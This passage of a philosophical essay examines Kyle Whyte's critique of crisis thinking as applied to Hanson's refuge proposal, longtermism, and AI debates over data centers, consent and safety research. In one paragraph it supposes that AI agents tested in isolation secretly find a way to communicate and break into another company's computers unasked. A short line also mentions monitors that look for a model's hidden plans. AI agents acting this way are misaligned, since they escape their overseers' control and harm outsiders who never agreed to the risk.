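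Hanson imagined secret rooms deep in a mine, full of supplies, with some way to watch the surface and block the entrance. A hundred people can't run an industrial society, so the survivors would have to start again with hunting and gathering. He suggested that the refuge could house "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers," who would bring their own tools and need the discipline to wait peacefully until it was time to come out. Perhaps they could take turns, coming from a protected region where they lived simply and kept their skills fresh.

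Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury attacked the proposal in a 2020 article in *International Relations*. In passages that Hanson quotes in his reply, they called it a display of "white possessive logic" and wrote that he "quite literally suggests" imprisoning and enslaving living people of color so that whiteness can regenerate. Hanson answered that he meant to hire skilled people and pay them whatever it took to gain their consent, as a hiker might hire a guide. He said he didn't much care about their race, and he asked how repopulating the world with people of color would promote whiteness.

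The chapter doesn't support the charge of slavery. "Disciplined" there most naturally means patient, as a commenter on Hanson's post pointed out, and people who take turns in a refuge aren't obviously prisoners. Hanson is an economist who also discusses subsidies and property rights in the chapter, so he more likely meant that they would be hired. But he doesn't discuss pay or consent there. He worked out the walls, the supplies and the genetic diversity, and mentioned consent only after somebody accused him of proposing slavery. Whyte objects to working out the technology first and considering consent afterward, even when nobody intends harm.

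Pay might not settle the matter either. A community of hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers could lose a great deal if its most skilled members went underground, even if they all went willingly. Their knowledge also tends to depend on a place. Someone who tells the seasons from particular insects and plants can't keep practising this in a mine, and the signs might be useless after a catastrophe.

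Hanson's own theory suggests another weakness. He counts "social capital," the ways people coordinate, among a society's most important assets, and he notes that places with plenty of it can recover quickly from devastating wars. A hundred skilled strangers would have little of it, much less than a community whose members already trusted one another. A planner who followed Whyte's epistemology of coordination would look for roughly that kind of trust.

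In the Overthink interview, Whyte says that his ancestors would not have felt threatened by the climate shifts that frighten people today, because they had invested in what he calls abundance. They had friendships across the Great Lakes region and grew many varieties of crops, so they could move or plant something else. This is a large claim about people who never faced today's warming, but it suggests that planners who want to preserve such skills should first help the peoples who have them keep their land. A bunker might still be better against something like an asteroid impact, which could ruin harvests everywhere at once.

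Mitchell and Chaudhury's quoted criticism of Hanson does not draw on Whyte. Whyte cites Mitchell in his 2018 essay on ancestral dystopias, and in *The Apocalypse from Below* (2024) the political theorist Joe Davidson lists Whyte, Mitchell and Chaudhury among critics who think that talk of a climate apocalypse presents some people's fears as everyone's. Their views are related, but one can accept Whyte's critique of crisis thinking without accepting the slavery reading.

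The scholar Delf Rothe makes a complaint that fits the refuge better. Quoted in Chipato and Chandler (2023), *After the end of the world*, he objects to theorists who value Indigenous knowledge only as far as white people can use it for their own survival. Rothe was not writing about Hanson, and in Hanson's plan the foragers would survive too. But Hanson values them for what they could do for humanity, and he doesn't ask what they might want from the arrangement.

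### The end of a world and the end of humanity

On the University of Oxford podcast *After the End*, a Navajo and Apache health researcher says of Indigenous peoples that "we will always be here." She means that they have survived every attempt to eradicate them, and that their ancestors planned for those who came later. This record is a good reason to ask these peoples how they survived, but it is weaker evidence that they always will. Peoples who did not survive conquest are missing from the evidence, and no people's past survival shows that they would live through a catastrophe that could kill everyone.

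Whyte's own ideas give a strong reason to treat extinction differently from past catastrophes. The Potawatomi had descendants who could rebuild a government, while extinction would leave no relationships to repair. Writers who say that the apocalypse has already happened can make the two sound alike.

Longtermists risk the opposite error, treating everything short of extinction as minor. Hanson writes that "on a cosmic scale it is a small matter" whether recovery takes one thousand years or one hundred thousand. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods quote at length the critic Claire Colebrook, who says that on Bostrom's view only the loss of intelligence would count as extinction, and anything else would count "'merely' as genocide." Bostrom doesn't call genocide minor, but his definition of existential catastrophe leaves out the destruction of a whole people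 if others go on to settle the stars, even though the loss would be just as permanent for that people.

Crary objects that Ord and MacAskill rank climate change below engineered pathogens and hostile AI because it is less likely to cause human extinction, even though it is already killing people, disproportionately those from racialized and Indigenous groups. A longtermist can reply that money should go where it reduces risk the most. That may be right for a fund devoted to preventing extinction, but it doesn't show that climate deaths matter less, or that those who caused them owe the victims nothing.

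Existential risk also includes more than extinction. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the dominant approach for defining it by the loss of very large amounts of value, based on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people don't share. On Bostrom's definition, people could live contentedly on Earth until the sun made it uninhabitable and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, because they never fulfilled humanity's potential.

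Whyte calls the Anishinaabe present dystopian because of what his people can no longer do together. Like longtermists, he measures a catastrophe partly by the possibilities it closes off. But he is concerned with a particular people's power to govern itself, while Bostrom adds up the value of everyone's future, whoever they turn out to be.

### Asking descendants or counting them

Bostrom's method multiplies the number of future people by how well they would live and by the chance that they will exist. In Whyte's imagined dialogue, a community asks what its descendants would want from it. The two approaches could lead to different conclusions about a refuge that really did use forced labor. If the refuge raised the odds of survival even slightly, Bostrom's method would favor it, but descendants might say they didn't want anyone enslaved on their behalf. His method would count that objection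 only if knowing about the slavery made them less happy.

But asking descendants doesn't guarantee justice. People are often grateful for what they inherit, however their ancestors got it, and Whyte himself thinks many early settlers would be delighted with the America their descendants enjoy. A settler in 1838 who consulted imagined descendants could easily have heard them approve of the removal. The dialogue also assumes that there will be descendants, so it can't measure how bad it would be to have none. And a community that asks only its own descendants may overlook other people's descendants, whom Bostrom's sum counts equally.

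The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Schuster and Woods discuss with approval, distrusted both approaches. He wrote that people should consult "not our successors' wishes (which can be of our own making)" but an obligation that stands above both generations. In his view, the living must leave behind a habitable world and people capable of responsibility, but they have no duty to perfect the future or maximize its benefits. This obligation rules out risking extinction, and it doesn't depend on counting possible people or guessing what descendants would say. The weak point is his justification for it. Jonas argued that humans ought to preserve their capacity for responsibility because evolution has given it to them, but many philosophers would deny that a duty follows from a biological fact.

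### Two replies to critics of apocalypse

Davidson, writing in the *American Political Science Review*, defends some of the apocalyptic politics that Whyte and others criticize. He agrees that talk of the end of the world is dangerous, because it can close off debate by presenting history as having only one path. But he compares it to war. Few people think every war is avoidable, so theorists ask which wars are just by looking at their causes, conduct and consequences.

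Davidson puts most weight on causes. He argues that people oppressed by the present order can use a vision of its end to understand their position and see new possibilities. He calls this apocalypse "from below" and defends it, but rejects apocalypse "from above," the visions of the powerful. Aims still matter to him, and he thinks nothing could redeem the visions of the Nazis or European colonizers.

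This is a useful correction to Whyte, whose examples of emergency talk come mostly from governments, companies and fairly privileged activists. Whyte's own description of life in his ancestors' dystopia arguably counts as an apocalypse from below. Longtermism, with its billionaire donors, would probably fail Davidson's test. But the test concerns whether a kind of politics is defensible. It can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, since the danger from an asteroid, for example, doesn't depend on who spots it.

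Chipato and Chandler object to the hopeful side of decolonial thought. They argue that Indigenous, Black and decolonial visions of a better future offer salvation while leaving the foundations of the present world intact, and that these visions can lead oppressed people to work on salvaging that world. Their alternative, the Black Horizon, is to refuse to imagine new futures and to concentrate on ending the present world of antiblackness.

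Whyte looks vulnerable to this. He asks existing states to respect consent and land rights, and his CV lists service on advisory bodies for the White House and the Department of the Interior. If those states depend on dispossession, better consultation may mainly help them last. The disputed consultation in Juchitán partly supports this suspicion.

But a community on an eroding coast has to decide where to live, and refusing to imagine a future doesn't help it choose. The Menominee kept a forest by bargaining with the government that had taken most of their land. They would have been worse off without it, even though Chipato and Chandler could rightly say that such successes leave the larger order in place.

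## Large language models and the claim that AI crises are new

Mich Ciurria, a disabled philosopher who works on critical disability theory, brought Whyte's idea into the debate about AI. In *LLMs and Crisis Epistemology* (2023), Ciurria discusses the crises that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have set off in work, education and democracy. Some people expect rich technology executives to solve these crises. Ciurria's first objection is that executives who profit from a crisis have an interest in keeping it going. This objection comes from the writer Naomi Klein, who uses "disaster capitalism" for the way elites exploit disasters to gain wealth and power.

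Ciurria takes her second objection from Whyte. She argues that calling the AI crises unprecedented is a pretext for dismissing what oppressed groups know. If nothing like these crises has happened before, nobody can learn about them from Indigenous or disabled people's histories. But she thinks these groups have lived through much the same thing for centuries, so they should be at the forefront of AI research, policy and public discussion.

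In a 2025 blog post, *Techno-fascists are Ruining the World*, Ciurria begins the history with the industrial revolution, when factory owners bound workers to machines while European colonizers enslaved and killed African and Indigenous peoples. In her view, little has changed. She reads Whyte as saying that a society rooted in kinship should govern technological change, not as opposing technology.

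Ciurria extends the argument to AI herself, since the essays she relies on are about climate change. She is also harsher than Whyte about motives. Whyte thinks people can fall into crisis thinking with the best intentions, though he adds that it can mask colonial and capitalist power. Ciurria's word "pretext" suggests that somebody finds the claim of newness convenient, and establishing that would take evidence about particular executives. Their vested interest is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

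Few other writers on AI seem to have used Whyte. Eschrich, McMullen and Sterman (2025), in *Speculative Design in Spiraling Time*, apply his work to computer interfaces, not to AI. Designers who mock up products from imagined futures usually judge them by how possible and desirable those futures are. Eschrich and colleagues suggest that designers could instead use the mock-ups to stage Whyte's dialogues with ancestors and descendants. Biira and Doğan (2026), in *The LIMITS of Time*, discuss a similar subject without citing him. Of the 159 papers they reviewed from a decade of workshops on computing and ecological limits, 51 dealt with time, explicitly or implicitly. They recommend learning from Anishinaabe ideas of time and from Indigenous resistance on the Isthmus of Tehuantepec.

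### Old harms and new mechanisms

Ciurria's claim about work is well supported, because employers have been replacing skilled workers with machines for two centuries. People have been taking things without consent for at least as long. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) introduced a series on how AI enriches a few people at the expense of communities "that have been dispossessed before." In *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, Bird (2025) makes a similar complaint about language models. He says companies turn public collections of text into private products, and that the unrestrained taking of data violates Indigenous sovereignty.

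Ciurria's best example is education. In a conference talk, *Techno-capitalism, Crisis Epistemology, and Disaster Ableism* (2026), she quotes Ronald Purser, a professor whose colleagues "suddenly behaved as if cheating had just been invented" when ChatGPT appeared. Many professors went back to handwritten exams, oral tests and proctoring. Ciurria remembers with dread when universities relied on these methods, which she says were built by and for nondisabled people. Professors revived them without consulting the students most affected. This fits Whyte's description well, since alarmed people acted fast, forgot the history and put the burden on others, though here they were mostly trying to keep AI out. Her explanation of the cheating is weaker. She thinks students turn to chatbots because education is boring and alienating, but a student who enjoys a course may still want to save ten hours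 on an essay.

It's harder to find precedents for what AI agents can do. These systems carry out long tasks on their own. Suppose a company is testing hundreds of agents in isolation from one another, and the agents find a way to communicate and break into another company's computers without being asked.

Parts of this would be familiar. People have long broken into computers, and since the 1980s self-copying programs have spread further than their creators intended. Companies have also long imposed risks on outsiders who never agreed to them, and calling the attack unprecedented would be a poor excuse for a company that could have foreseen it. But programs that organize an attack their developer never intended have no obvious counterpart in the history of colonialism or disability, and an engineer couldn't learn from that history how to prevent such an attack.

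Ciurria's choice between new and old is too stark, because a crisis can have a new mechanism and still hurt the same people as earlier crises, as climate change does. Someone who calls the agents' behavior unprecedented can also study how companies have treated the people who bear the risks, without contradiction.

### What experience qualifies people to decide

Ciurria wants oppressed groups to lead research as well as policy. Experience of past crises is more useful for policy than for research. A people that has been through several sham consultations will probably recognize the next one sooner than an engineer would. That experience doesn't help anyone judge whether a monitoring program will detect a model's hidden plans.

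People can also have a right to be consulted even if they have no expertise, just as a patient can refuse an operation without knowing how to perform it. Even if AI were new in every respect, the people it affects would be entitled to a say in what happens to them. Ciurria could therefore give up the historical argument and keep much of her conclusion about policy, although a right to be consulted is weaker than a right to lead.

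Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024), in *Abundant intelligences*, would resist a sharp line between technical questions and questions about people's interests. They describe an Indigenous-led research program to design AI from Indigenous knowledge. Their method follows other Indigenous scholars, such as Linda Tuhiwai Smith. They criticize a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure intelligence by an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many environments. They argue that this definition makes intelligence a property of one self-contained individual and neglects the relationships that any agent enters.

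They are right that somebody has to decide what a system should be good at, and that a community often knows this better than the engineers do. But their program also works closely with experienced AI researchers to make sure it understands the technology. That seems more workable than putting either group in charge of everything.

Indigenous peoples do not share one position on AI. In a joint statement, the activist groups Honor the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network criticized the National Congress of American Indians for supporting generative AI and the huge data centers it needs. They said this support had pitted tribal nations against each other. Anyone who wants to put oppressed groups at the forefront will have to decide which members speak for those groups, and Whyte's account of kinship gives little help with that.

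### A data center in Alberta

Data centers are the part of AI that most resembles Whyte's own cases, because each one occupies particular land near people who can object to it. In northern Alberta, for example, developers want to build Wonder Valley, a multibillion-dollar data center and industrial park. The site overlaps treaty territory, and the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has publicly contested the plan, according to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Peoples Push Back as Data Centers Expand Across North America* (2026).

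The dispute can illustrate Whyte's ideas, though the comparison is not his or Ciurria's. Someone telling linear time would ask how many months remain until the computers are running, while someone telling kinship time would ask whether the nation trusts the developers enough to negotiate and whether it could still say no. As in Oaxaca, a consultation that starts after the developers have chosen the site would come too late, and a refusal might only move the project to a nearby site.

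A consent process can also end in agreement. Many people who spoke to Mongabay after a 2026 UN meeting on Indigenous rights were worried about their land, water and food (*Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers*, 2026). Some thought data centers could create opportunities for Indigenous people, as long as developers respected free, prior and informed consent and let them participate meaningfully.

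A language model is harder to fit into this scheme. Once a company releases one, it can affect people in every country, and no single community can refuse it on behalf of the rest.

### Similar conclusions without Whyte

Several other critics of AI reach conclusions close to Ciurria's from different starting points. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) argues from Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, not from Whyte, and proposes that people could accept AI systems as kin. When Archer Pechawis, its Cree co-author, raised the idea at a dinner party of mostly Native friends, most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One guest later wrote that AI had been "advanced already as exploitative, capitalist technology."

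Whyte's own idea of kinship, which involves consent, trust and reciprocity, fits large language models poorly. It's hard to see how anyone could have that kind of relationship with a system that a company can alter or withdraw whenever it likes.

Pechawis fears AI that works for governments and corporations according to the values that fostered genocide against Indigenous people, and that repeats its creators' mistakes with greater consequences. This fear is close to Whyte's idea of colonial déjà vu. Pechawis says he isn't worried about rogue superintelligences destroying humanity. Agents that broke into outside systems against their developer's wishes would fit neither description very well, since they would belong to a corporation but not do what it wanted.

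In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) base their argument on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's claim that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety, which they define as work on the dangers of highly capable systems, grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the papers and overtook AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

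This result comes partly from how the papers were categorized. The models assigned each paper to a single class based on its title and abstract, and the definitions counted discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias would rarely have been classed as safety. The 254 papers focused on race are stronger evidence. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety, and 55 percent appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 percent of all the papers. Silva and Oduro have decent evidence that the two fields study different people's problems, but less evidence about why.

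Syed Mustafa Ali (2019) goes further in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, arguing that talk of existential risk from AI is part of a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical," for maintaining white dominance when nonwhite people contest it. In his summary, he bases the argument on critical race theory and decolonial thought and does not mention Whyte. Even if Ali is right about who benefits from the warnings, that wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is.

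### Racing and slowing down

People invoke urgency about AI for opposite purposes. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes those who warn of catastrophe from accelerationists, who want to unleash AI as a transformative force. An accelerationist who fears losing to a rival will want to build faster, while someone who fears catastrophe may want everyone to slow down.

Whyte's objection applies easily to the AI race. A company or government that has to beat a rival will treat every month of consultation as lost time, and may excuse the harm it does in the same way American politicians excused the harm at Celilo Falls.

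Warnings about superintelligence share some of the vocabulary of crisis thinking. A position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch sums up the case as "an unprecedented level of risk" that people must prevent "as an urgent priority." But Whyte objects to the harm that people excuse in order to act quickly, and a request to wait doesn't usually require taking anyone's land. Critics of AI also sound urgent. Bird writes that global crises are reaching a tipping point, but he recommends slowness and community-led work.

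A warning can still push other people's problems aside. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, answering a question about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter." That is true, but it gives people alive now no reason to put up with surveillance.

Slowing down also does not secure anyone's consent by itself. The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers that require them to act, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over a model. Silva and Oduro point out that the companies design these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or community consultation, and that most do not include racial harm among those dangers.

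Suppose one of these companies delayed training its next model by two months to make it safer. If the delay made the model less likely to break into other people's systems, it would protect people who never agreed to that risk. But the company would still decide how long to wait and what to do with the time. The disputed consultation in Juchitán over a single wind farm took four times as long as this delay. In kinship time, the pause would last until the people exposed to the risk had good reason to trust the company, and no institution can now judge that on everyone's behalf.
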